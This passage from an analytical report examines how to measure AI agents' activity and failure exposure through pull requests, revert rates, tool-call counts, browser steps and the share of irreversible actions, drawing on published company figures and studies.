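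The larger problem is the work that never becomes a pull request. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026. If the 275 million pull requests averaged 2.6 commits each, as in *AIDev*, they would account for about 700 million commits, or a tenth of the total. The real share could be several times higher, because the *AIDev* average comes from well-known public projects in 2025. Even so, developers and agents seem to send most commits to GitHub without a pull request. Replit's agent, which builds apps from users' descriptions, has made about 9 million commits on public GitHub without opening any pull requests. Pull request counts also leave out agents that send emails, update customer records or run commands on a server.

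The pull request works best as a unit for measuring exposure to faulty code. Faulty code reaches a product only when someone merges it (adds it to the main version of the project), so the right exposure for that harm is the number of pull requests merged. Even unmerged pull requests take up reviewers' time and can set off automated tests that run their code, and those harms should be measured against the number opened.

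A pull request can be approved without a second person reviewing it. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests merged from 30 July to 28 August 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. It found that 44% had a review from a human other than the author. Given the sample size, the reviewed share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 50%. Amplifying excluded small personal projects because so many people merge their own work there, so the reviewed share across all of public GitHub is presumably lower. Private company projects may have stricter rules.

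A pull request merged without a second reviewer may still have been checked. When an agent works through a developer's account, the developer is listed as the author and may have read every line. But some merges happen quickly. The median time to merge for Devin's pull requests was 20 minutes without a review and 1.8 hours with one. The rate of failures per pull request therefore depends on both the agent and the checking, so the same agent could have a different rate in a project with stricter reviews.

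### From opened to merged to reverted

Developers merge most pull requests, including most of those from agents. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes a GitHub chart that shows 220 million merged pull requests a month in 2026. At most 275 million were opened in September, which suggests a merge rate of at least 80% if the chart's latest month is close to September. Amplifying gives recent merge rates of 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and 67.6% for Copilot. In an earlier count covering eight weeks, Amplifying found that 78,769 of 115,560 pull requests from Copilot's agent were merged, or 68.2%.

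These merge rates are not success rates. Copilot has the lowest of the three, but humans reviewed nearly all of its merged pull requests and fewer than half of Codex's. More review probably leads to more rejections, including of code that would have been merged elsewhere. People also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a change of plan, and merged pull requests can still contain unnoticed bugs.

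Reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change, are a closer measure of failure. Counting reverts per thousand merged pull requests, for agents and for people, would give a failure rate with a human baseline. The large public datasets do not yet provide this rate. Li and colleagues say *AIDev* could help answer which agent pull requests need no revert or urgent fix. Amplifying's sample of merged work records reviews, waiting times and whether the change touched a test, but not later reverts.

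Small differences in the revert rate would matter at this scale. If the merge rates of 68% to 91% held for all 110 million pull requests from a single month, projects would have merged between 74 and 100 million of them. Each additional revert per thousand merged pull requests would then mean 74,000 to 100,000 more reverts a month.

Reverts are also an imperfect measure. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, so the revert rate misses many failures. It also includes working changes that a team no longer wanted. GitHub could calculate the rate across private projects, but it sells one of the agents it would be assessing. It would need to publish its method for others to have much confidence in the result.

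A human baseline is also getting harder to find. If unmarked agents did a large part of the work attributed to people in 2026, comparing agents with people would tend to understate any difference between them. Pull requests from before 2025 would give a cleaner baseline, although projects and reviewing habits have changed since then.

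## How many tool calls do agents make, and who can count them?

Nobody publishes a total for agents' tool calls, but a few companies have released counts for their own products. Two of the largest counts come from Atlassian, which makes workplace software, and GitHub Copilot. Atlassian counts over five million tool calls per working day, and Liu and colleagues found 775 million in one week of Copilot logs. Which calls a count includes depends on where the company sits between the model and the tool.

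### Three places to count a tool call

Many of the published figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives agents a common way to call tools on a server, a program that may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines. Neo4j's *Getting started with MCP servers* follows one call. A developer asks Cursor, the code editor, to find the bottleneck between five parts of an application. Cursor sends the conversation to a model, which returns an instruction to query a Neo4j database. Cursor forwards the query to Neo4j's server, which runs it, and the result goes back to the model. The model provider, the software running the agent (here Cursor) and the server's owner could each count this call.

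The model provider can count every tool call its models request, including commands meant for the user's own computer. It often learns the result too, because the agent software includes it in the next request to the model. But the provider may not know whether a person approved the call or what the call changed. It also may not be able to group calls into sessions when another company builds an agent on its API, because the requests arrive separately and the company doesn't have to mark which ones belong together. Anthropic therefore sampled individual tool calls, not sessions, when it studied how other companies' agents use its models.

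The software running the agent has the fullest record because it handles the user's message, the model's output, any request for approval and the result of each call. Claude Code, for example, can export records that include a conversation identifier and the name of the tool, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software. But these records are scattered across thousands of companies and personal computers. Only the agent's developer can add them up, and only if its users' software sends them back.

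The owner of a server can count only the calls that reach it. When the agent repaired auth.ts, all five tool calls ran on the developer's machine, so no outside server would have recorded them. The same is true of most commands and file edits by a coding agent that runs locally. Even MCP calls often stay out of public view. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) includes accounts from 46 engineers and an interview with Jeremiah Lowin, who created a popular framework for building MCP servers. Lowin estimated that perhaps ten public servers were heavily used, while many companies ran servers only for their own staff.

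A server's owner also knows little about why a call arrived. PostHog, which sells product analytics software, gets around this by including a question in each of its MCP tools about why the agent is making the call. Agents answer 92% of the time, according to PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*. PostHog also relies mostly on agents to identify their own model. In October 2026, the agent named its model in 71% of cases, the client software supplied it in 5%, and no model was recorded in 24%.

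Server counts of sessions are also unreliable. Orosz and Nilsson note that public servers have thousands of daily users but millions of daily sessions. That is hundreds of sessions per person per day, so a "session" there can't be a piece of work in the usual sense and is more likely a connection that software opens automatically. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) describes a July release of MCP in which every request carries all the information needed to process it. A server no longer has to keep track of an agent's earlier requests, which makes it easier to run but probably makes sessions harder to reconstruct.

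### The few absolute counts

Atlassian's figures are the most useful of those from a server's owner, because they include calls, users and the share of calls that change something. In August 2026, Atlassian reported more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP server, which connects agents to products such as Jira, where teams track their work. More than one million people used the server each month. With 21 working days in a month, the average is:

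5 million × 21 ÷ 1 million ≈ 105 tool calls per user per month

That is about five per working day. Atlassian gives both inputs as minimums, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower, and weekend calls would add to it. As with coding agents, the typical user probably makes far fewer calls than the average.

Nearly a third of the calls are writes, such as creating a work item or updating its status. This implies about 1.6 million actions per working day, or a little over 30 per user per month. Few other public figures separate actions from reading. Atlassian published these numbers in a post promoting the product and did not explain its method, so it is unclear whether the total includes failed calls.

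A hundred calls a month is not many for an agent. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied averaged 101 tool calls each, about as many as the average Atlassian user's agents send to the server in a month. The two groups of users differ, and many Atlassian users surely run agents for other work too, but a single server receives only the calls that involve its own product.

Resend, a service for sending email from software, passed one million MCP calls in a month in the summer of 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The number of emails agents sent matters because sending can't be undone, but the published total does not separate sending from other calls, such as checking whether a message arrived.

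Salesforce, which sells customer management software, publishes much larger numbers in its own unit. *The Agentic Work Unit* defines the unit as one discrete task by an agent, which can be a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked. The repair of auth.ts had one prompt, five tool calls and four model calls, so it would come to ten units if every model call counted as a completed chain of reasoning, and six if none did. Salesforce's published total also covers AI features in Slack, its messaging product.

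Salesforce has also changed how it counts. Salesforce (2026) reported 3.2 billion units for the three months to the end of July. In December the company reported 7.2 billion for the following quarter and compared it with a "recalibrated" 4 billion for the earlier one, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. Growth is 80% on the new basis and 125% using the two figures as first published. An earlier total is also inconsistent. Salesforce had counted 2.4 billion units by the end of January 2026, and its *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* adds 1.6 billion for the next quarter but gives a running total of 3.8 billion, which is 200 million short of the sum and too large a gap for rounding to explain.

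| Product | Published count | Per day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | 775 million in a week of June 2026 | 111 million | Tool calls in a sample of logs |
| Atlassian's MCP server | Over 5 million per working day | Over 5 million | Tool calls received |
| Resend's MCP server | Over 1 million in a month | Over 32,000 | Tool calls received |
| Salesforce's agents and AI features | 7.2 billion in a quarter | 78 million | Prompts, reasoning chains and tool calls |

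Copilot's daily figure is 22 times Atlassian's, though it comes from a single coding agent. Server counts are therefore a poor guide to the total number of tool calls. They are more informative about agents' effects on shared business systems, where a mistaken change reaches other people immediately.

### Growth rates, shares and downloads

The most striking published figure gives growth without a starting count. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which cites a post on X, MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level. They more than doubled in August alone. If ChatGPT users made 10,000 of these calls a day in January, they made 980,000 a day in August, but if they started at a million, they reached 98 million. Without the January number, an estimate of exposure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

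Over the same months, OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find and extending MCP support to tools that take actions. Some of the growth therefore reflects wider access to a feature that few people could fully use in January. If OpenAI also moved existing connections to MCP, the count would rise even if agents made no more tool calls.

A growth rate can show how much expected failures would have grown if the failure rate per call had stayed the same. For ChatGPT's calls through MCP, both calls and expected failures would have grown 98-fold. This assumes a constant mix of calls, because a shift from reading calendars to sending invitations would make the average call riskier.

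Growth from a tiny base can look just as dramatic. *dbt MCP docs-tool calls per month* (2026), a chart from the data software company dbt Labs, shows 338 for March, 1,113 for April and 6,774 for the first half of May, with the last increase labeled +508%. The May figure is about 480 a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of Atlassian's volume. These figures may not even be counts of calls, since the chart's title refers to calls but its axis refers to unique accounts.

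Other companies report growth in mixed or different units. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said agents' use of the company's applications had risen sixfold. That figure combines MCP calls with command-line calls. Railway, a service for running software, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% between July and August, but that figure doesn't show how many calls each user made.

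Shares have the same limitation. In one week of October 2026, Anthropic's models accounted for 64.8% of use on PostHog's leaderboard, OpenAI's for 32.1% and xAI's for 2.1%. PostHog does not give the number of calls, and the percentages would be the same whether there were ten thousand or ten million. The three shares add up to 99%, so they apparently leave out calls with no model on record. If those calls were 24% of the total, Anthropic's true share could be from 49% to 73%.

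Package downloads measure exposure even less directly. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites an estimate by the directory Pulse MCP that local MCP servers were downloaded 67 million times in April 2026. Automated systems can download the same package many times a day without anyone using it, while a person who installed it once may make thousands of calls. Nordic APIs divides the downloads by an estimated 50 million developers to get more than one per developer per month, but this assumes that a developer chose to make each download. Downloads are more useful for comparing the popularity of tools, which is how the UK AI Security Institute used them in a study of MCP tools.

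### What a usable record contains

An analyst needs a record of each tool call to calculate failure rates. The main attempt to standardise these records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logging what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for steps such as starting an agent and running a tool. A separate document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers the model call that requests the tool. This separation lets an analyst distinguish tool calls the model requested from those the software carried out.

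| Field | What it is needed for | OpenTelemetry's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | Grouping calls into one piece of work | A conversation identifier, when available |
| Agent and parent agent | Tracing a subagent's calls back to the original request | An agent identifier and name, with the parent found through links between spans |
| Tool | Counting each kind of call separately | The tool's name |
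| Read or write | Separating actions from reading | No dedicated field |
| Approval | Knowing whether a person agreed to the call | No dedicated field |
| Outcome | Separating completed calls from failed ones | An error type, if the operation failed |

The two missing fields are among the most important for safety. A company can add its own, but then its records will not match anyone else's. For many tools, a fixed list can separate reading from writing, since a tool that creates a work item, for example, always writes. A shell tool can do either, so the analyst needs the text of the command. That text may be missing, because OpenTelemetry's conventions make conversation content optional and companies have good privacy reasons to leave it out.

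The outcome field covers only technical errors, so when an agent deletes the wrong file, the call counts as successful and has no error type. Most failed calls do no harm. On PostHog's server, error rates ranged from 1.7% to 5.0% among the ten client programs with the most calls, and 29% of the errors were validation failures, which typically means the server rejected badly formed input. These rates measure how well PostHog's server works, but are weak evidence of how often agents do something their users did not want.

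The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including the addition of MCP and a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development. It tells existing logging software to keep using the older format by default, so two companies can follow the conventions and still record the same call under different names. Anyone combining their logs would have to translate the fields first.

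### How one call becomes several in the count

Even complete records can give the wrong total. It is easy to overcount tool instructions in the model provider's logs, because the software resends the whole history with each model call. In the repair of auth.ts, the four outputs contained five tool instructions, and the inputs to the second, third and fourth model calls repeated one, three and five of them. Someone who searched all the inputs and outputs would count 14 instructions.

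Retries need more care. If a server rejects an email because the address is malformed and the agent's second attempt succeeds, that counts as one action. If the server sent the first email but the confirmation got lost, a successful retry sends a second email. That counts as two actions, and removing every repeated call from the log would hide the duplicate.

When one tool call sets off others, as when an agent starts a subagent, counting every call inflates the total. A count of actions should include the calls that had an effect, not the one that delegated the work. A similar problem arises when an agent has access to hundreds of tools. Neon, a database company, describes how agent software now searches a catalogue, reads a tool's description and only then executes the tool. If the log records each step as a tool call, one action appears as three calls.

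Proxies, programs that pass calls on to another server, add records without adding calls. Companies use them to control which tools their agents can reach. The documentation for FastMCP, Lowin's framework, shows that one call through a proxy produces a record from the client, another from the proxy and more from the remote server. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, which may require looking at a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents. The request involves no actions, but if it took one call for each of these four sources, and the client, proxy and remote server each logged every call once, there would be 12 records. One retry would bring the total to 15.

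Analysts can avoid most of this by counting at a single point, preferably in the software running the agent, and using the other records to check the count. According to OpenObserve, another monitoring company, MCP requests can carry an identifier that links the client's records to the server's, so an analyst with both sets can tell when two records describe the same call. This works well within a company but rarely between companies, which have little reason to share their logs.

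Adding published totals together could therefore count some calls twice. For example, when a ChatGPT user asks about a task in Jira, the same call can appear in both OpenAI's count and Atlassian's. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large the overlap is.

Counting tool calls can also understate what an agent did. An agent may write a script that sends 500 emails and then run it with one command, which the log records as a single tool call. More than half of the tool calls on PostHog's server involve SQL, a language for working with databases. On a database that allows changes, one SQL instruction can alter a single row or every row in a table. A safety team would need to count the emails sent or the rows changed as well as the calls.

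## How often do agents operate browsers and desktops, and how many steps does a session take?

In computer use, an agent operates a browser or desktop by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. It may make dozens of tool calls to get one thing done, so counting calls can overstate how much it does. The count can also understate an agent's activity, as when a script sends 500 emails in one call.

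### One step at a time

Computer use follows the same loop as other agent work, except that each tool call returns a new view of the screen. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes this loop for browser agents. The software sends the model the browser's current state as a screenshot, text describing the page's structure, or both. The model returns an instruction, such as a click on a particular button, and the software carries it out and captures the new state.

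*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 basic operations for agents in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks: four kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, moving the mouse, typing text, pressing a key, waiting and ending the task. Each operation does very little, so even picking from a drop-down menu usually takes two clicks, one to open the menu and one to select an option.

An agent that already knows which flight the user wants could book it through an airline's programming interface with one call containing the flight number, the passenger's details and the payment. On a website, it has to fill in a form. Wang and colleagues built a site to test this, with text fields, date pickers, radio buttons, drop-down menus, toggles and scrolling areas. On a similar site, a booking might take 33 steps. The numbers below are invented but realistic.

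| Part of the booking | Steps | Does it commit the user to anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Select "return trip" | 1 | No |
| Enter two airports (click, type, pick a suggestion) | 6 | No |
| Pick two dates | 5 | No |
| Choose a cabin class | 2 | No |
| Search, wait and scroll through the results | 3 | No |
| Select both flights | 2 | No |
| Fill in four passenger fields | 8 | No |
| Submit the passenger details | 1 | Partly, because the airline now has personal data |
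| Decline extras and choose a saved card | 4 | No |
| Press "Pay" | 1 | Yes |

Suppose the agent books the wrong flight one time in 300. Its failure rate is one in 300 per call through the programming interface but about one in 10,000 per step on the screen, even though the same number of travellers get the wrong ticket.

An agent's mistake can also come many steps before the harm it causes. If an agent picks the wrong date for a booking, the error does no harm until the agent presses "Pay", so a person who checks the booking before then can still catch it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet proceeds on its own once started, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

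### How many steps do benchmark tasks take?

Jia and colleagues measured how much tools shorten desktop tasks. They gave agents 361 OSWorld tasks, first with screen operations only and then with the option of calling 158 tools through MCP. In one task, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen but one with a tool. The average savings were much smaller. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps per task.

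| Model | Average steps, screen only | Average steps, with tools | Tasks completed, screen only | Tasks completed, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.7 | 20.1 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.6 | 21.1 | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 23.8 | 23.0 | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 29.7 | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 44.8 | 32.1 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.5 | 37.2 | 13.9% | 14.8% |

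Tools cut the average number of steps by 3% to 28% for five of the six models and raised it by 22% for Qwen2.5-VL, which used them badly. The savings were modest partly because 111 of the tasks had no tool that would make them quicker, and partly because the models often failed to use a suitable tool. Even Claude 4 Sonnet both made the right choice about using tools and finished the task only 36% of the time.

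The researchers chose the tasks and the step limit, so these averages don't estimate how many steps agents take in real use. The limit has a large effect. Using only the screen, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 11.9 steps per task when limited to 15, and 24.7 on the same tasks when limited to 50. The averages apparently include failed attempts, and o3's average of 44.8 suggests that many of its runs continued until they reached the limit.

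The models also date from 2025, and newer ones complete far more computer tasks. Newer models probably waste fewer steps per task, but people may also give them longer tasks. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for how screen use compares with direct tools than for current step counts. If a company adds direct tools to its product, an agent may do the same work in fewer steps, so a drop in steps doesn't necessarily mean less exposure.

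### What Perplexity has published

Perplexity, an AI search company, has released the most detailed public data on a browser agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Perplexity, studied its Comet browser from its launch on July 9 to October 22, 2025. They counted a query as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, such as an email program, through a direct connection. They did not count queries that only searched the web.

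The data cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, but these totals include ordinary questions. The study's chart of agentic queries does not show the actual numbers. If the total were 200 million queries, the agent would have handled 2 million at a 1% share and 40 million at a 20% share.

Half of all agentic queries in the chart came in the last 21 days, after Perplexity had opened Comet to everyone. The daily average in those three weeks was about four times that of the preceding 85 days.

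The study does not report steps either. The researchers excluded the rare queries that triggered more than one call to control the browser or an outside application, so each agentic query in their data corresponds to one call. But a single call to take over the browser presumably covers many clicks, so counting each query as one action would miss nearly all the steps in a task like booking a flight.

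Among queries about flights and other transport, 93% involved searching and 9.5% involved booking. Transport bookings made up 0.26% of all agentic queries, lodging bookings 0.10%, and restaurant bookings 0.09%. In about 20% of queries about shopping for goods, the agent added products to a cart. Purchases of goods were too rare to appear in the published breakdown, which leaves out tasks found in 5% or fewer of a category's queries. Many people apparently let the agent fill the cart and then completed the purchase themselves, or never bought anything.

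An AI classifier assigned these labels, and its task labels matched a reference set 81% of the time. Its errors could easily be large compared with a share as small as 0.26%. The study also excludes business accounts, and early users of a new browser may have been more adventurous, or more careful with their money, than later users.

Perplexity's 2026 data cover Computer, a product that carries out whole tasks and can work across many applications. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions in which people gave nearly the same opening request to Computer and to Perplexity's ordinary search product. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. As with coding agents, running time isn't a reliable guide to the number of steps.

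The lead researcher gives some counts in a Substack post (jeremyzyang), also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. Computer called outside applications through direct connections in 7.9% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 15 such calls, some to fetch data and others to take actions. Computer asked the user for approval in 24.2% of sessions, and users stopped it in 3.7%. These figures come from the 10,000 matched pairs of sessions, which exclude tasks that people gave only to Computer. Neither the paper's summary nor the post gives the total number of sessions.

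### Users without sessions, and sessions without steps

Only user numbers are public for OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Agent. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that the agent reached four million paying weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users. A few months later, the number had fallen below one million. Each weekly user must have started at least one session, so the peak week had at least four million sessions and possibly several times as many.

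In July 2026, OpenAI reported a larger but less specific figure of 10 million combined weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent that works across a person's apps and files. The Next Web (2026) notes that this is a company estimate and does not count the agents that people ran. Codex alone had about eight million weekly users by mid-July, so the total mostly reflects a coding product. It also does not show how often either agent operated a browser.

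Anthropic and Google both offer agents that work inside the Chrome browser, but neither appears to publish how many users, sessions or steps these agents have. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, but that figure includes people who only asked it questions.

Even a session count would group together sessions with very different amounts of work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, gave three browser agents a short instruction to fill in an online survey. Perplexity's agent finished all ten attempts, Claude finished five and Gemini none. An unfinished session still counts as exposure, because the agent may have entered data or changed a setting before it stopped.

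The largest session count comes from Browserbase, which hosts browsers for other companies' agents. In announcing its own agent product, launched on June 30, Browserbase (2026) reported more than 35 million browser sessions a month, or over a million a day. Sourcery's *Browserbase Raises $40M* reported 50 million sessions in total by the company's 2025 funding round. At the current rate, Browserbase would host that many in about six weeks.

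The 35 million figure may be out of date. *Browserbase*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives the same figure for November 2026, across 10,000 customers. Sacra also estimates that annualised revenue rose from $5 million at the end of 2025 to $45 million in October 2026. With growth that fast, the number of sessions probably changed over five months, though the figures could also match because the announcement was edited later.

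Not all of these sessions involve an agent. Browserbase defines a session as one browser, which either an agent or a conventional program can control. One of its products turns an agent's first run into a script that repeats the job in 20 seconds instead of three minutes. If the script runs without a model, one agent session can lead to thousands of sessions without an agent.

Many of the sessions also seem to involve only reading. Browserbase says that Ramp, a finance company, uses the service to fetch receipts from merchants' websites. Browserbase's *Customer stories* also include a company that checks 2,500 local government meetings every day. Counts for individual customers are much smaller than the total. For example, Browserbase says Airtable's agent platform ran more than 300,000 sessions between April and early July 2026, or roughly 100,000 a month.

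| Product | Users | Sessions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet, July to October 2025 | Millions for the browser, hidden for the agent | Not published | Not published |
| Perplexity Computer, February to May 2026 | Not published | Not published | Only calls to outside applications |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | 4 million paying users a week at peak, later under 1 million | Not published | Not published |
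| Codex and ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | 10 million a week combined | Not published for browser use | Not published for browser use |
| Claude in Chrome | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Gemini in Chrome | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Browserbase, 2026 | 10,000 business customers | Over 35 million a month | Not published |

None of these companies publishes the average number of screen steps per session. Browserbase's sessions would contain 175 million steps a month at five steps each, or 1.75 billion at 50.

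### Why a click is a poor unit

Even an exact count of steps would be hard to interpret, because the same operation can scroll a page, open a menu or place an order. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that sends cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that clicks a mouse. The name of a general tool doesn't show what a call did, as is also true of a shell tool.

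Stein found that tools for changing things, as opposed to reading or analysing them, grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General tools for operating browsers and computers drove the increase. But Stein measured usage by downloads and classified whole tools, so a mouse tool counts as a tool for changing things even if agents mostly use it to open menus and move between pages.

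For computer use, a log also needs the page's address, the button's label and the page's state before and after the step. The label alone is not enough because "Continue" may lead to another form on one site and charge a card on another. Agents that work from screenshots may log only a click's position, which can't be interpreted without the image. Some companies already have the necessary records. According to Sacra, Browserbase by default records a replay of each session, along with page changes and network traffic, so it could in principle distinguish orders from scrolling.

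Website owners can see an order but often can't tell that an agent placed it. Wang and colleagues tested seven browser agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and it caught only one. Their own classifier detected all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, though only on the researchers' test site. Keystroke counts would also not be comparable between agents, because some paste text into a field all at once and others type it one key at a time. The same 40-character address can therefore produce one event or 40.

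Counting what the steps achieved, such as orders placed or messages sent, avoids these problems. The flight booking would then count as one purchase, whether the agent made it with one call or 33 steps. But if the risk is that text planted on a web page will mislead the agent, every page it opens could cause a failure, even if it never clicks anything that commits the user.

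## What share of agent actions can do lasting harm?

The best public estimate, from Anthropic, is that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Irreversible calls can account for most of the potential harm despite their small share, and some harm comes from calls that look safe on their own.

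### What Anthropic measured

The sample consists of single calls, not whole sessions. For each one, Claude looked at the instructions and conversation that led up to it and scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Calls that carry out a person's direct orders score low on autonomy, and calls where the agent decides for itself what to do score high. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

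| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These scores show that risk differs from irreversibility. Showing a medical record changes nothing, yet it has the highest risk score in the table. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a mistaken one does little damage. The 0.8% therefore only approximates the share of calls that can do lasting harm. It includes trivial calls that can't be undone and leaves out serious ones that can be, such as a faulty fix that breaks a live application for a day before someone removes it.

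Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound, like Anthropic's other estimates of human involvement.

These overall figures don't show how often people were involved in irreversible calls. If the 27% of calls without a human were spread evenly across reversible and irreversible calls, about 2,200 in every million calls would be irreversible with nobody involved. The true number could be close to zero if developers require approval for irreversible calls, or much higher if they don't. Human approval may also become rarer over time, as it does in Claude Code, where the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from about 20% to over 40% as users gain experience.

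### How reliable is the 0.8%?

With nearly a million calls, sampling error is small, but labelling errors could be large. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls it labelled irreversible would be false alarms. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true number would be closer to 16,000. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but it could not inspect customers' calls by hand because of privacy constraints.

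Some of the calls were also simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. Including simulated calls probably makes the riskiest groups look more common than they are in real use.

The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 calls in a session, all reversible, while a customer service agent makes three, one of which sends an email. One of the 103 calls is irreversible, or about 1%, but half of the sessions contain an irreversible action. As agents spread beyond software, the share of calls that are irreversible could rise well above 0.8% even if each kind of agent behaves as before.

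Anthropic's analysis counts every tool call as an action, including calls that only read. If a third of calls change something, roughly the share of writes on Atlassian's server, the 8,000 irreversible calls are about 2.4% of the calls that change something.

### What Stein measured

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools available to agents rather than the calls agents make. He began with 73,338 possible MCP servers, found mostly on GitHub. The 19,388 that passed his checks offered 177,436 tools. A Claude model sorted these into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model. Human experts labelled samples without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 81% of the time.

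Action tools made up 65% of downloads by February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024, although they were only 36% of the tools published. Among tools from registered companies, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. Developers publish more tools for reading than for acting, but the most frequently installed servers have a high proportion of action tools.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a work task in a US Department of Labor database, and then to an occupation. The database includes a survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation or money. Stein treated scores below 50 out of 100 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium, and above 75 as high.

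Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems management. Finance is the main exception, with more high-stakes tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

This method scores the occupation linked to a tool rather than each call. A tool that processes medical images is linked to a high-stakes occupation even if it can't prescribe anything. A general tool for clicking a mouse may be linked to ordinary computer work, even though one of its clicks could approve a bank transfer.

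Downloads are also a poor stand-in for calls, since one installation can lead to thousands of calls or none. Download counts leave out servers that companies host remotely, and only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data.

Stein also had to credit each download to every tool on the server, because package registries don't record which tools an agent uses. Suppose a server has three tools that change records and one that reads them. Action tools would get 75% of the credit for each download, even if an agent made 97 calls to read records and only three to change them.

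### Why both figures can be right

The two studies' figures can both be correct, even though 65% of usage involves tools that can change something and only 0.8% of calls are irreversible. An agent with such a tool may still spend most of its calls reading, and most changes are easy to undo. For example, a developer can restore an earlier version of a file, and many clicks only open a menu.

The figures are compatible, but neither confirms the other. Stein studied public MCP tools, while Anthropic's sample covered any tool that its customers connected to Claude. Stein did not measure reversibility and suggests it for later work. His results show that agents have more ways to do something permanent than they did in 2024, but not whether irreversible calls have become a larger share of the total.

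### Weighting calls by severity

A plain count gives a file read and a large payment the same weight. A weighted count multiplies the number of calls in each class by the severity of a failure in that class, and adds up the results:

W = Σₖ (nₖ × sₖ)

Here *n* is the number of calls in class *k*, and *s* is the harm from one failed call in that class. The example below divides a million calls into three classes. It uses Anthropic's share of irreversible calls and assumes that about a third of all calls change something. The severities are invented, with a failed reversible action set at 1. On that scale, if a wrong edit takes five minutes to fix, the harm from a failed irreversible action is equivalent to just over eight hours' work.

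| Class | Calls | Share of calls | Severity | Weighted count | Share of weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 670,000 | 67% | 0.01 | 6,700 | 0.6% |
| Reversible actions | 322,000 | 32.2% | 1 | 322,000 | 28.5% |
| Irreversible actions | 8,000 | 0.8% | 100 | 800,000 | 70.9% |

The 8,000 irreversible actions make up less than 1% of the calls but over two thirds of the weighted total. Their weighted share depends heavily on the severity assigned to a failure. It would be about 20% with a severity of 10 and 96% with a severity of 1,000. It exceeds half once one failure is at least 41 times as bad as a wrong edit, which seems plausible for payments and deleted databases but not for meeting reminders.

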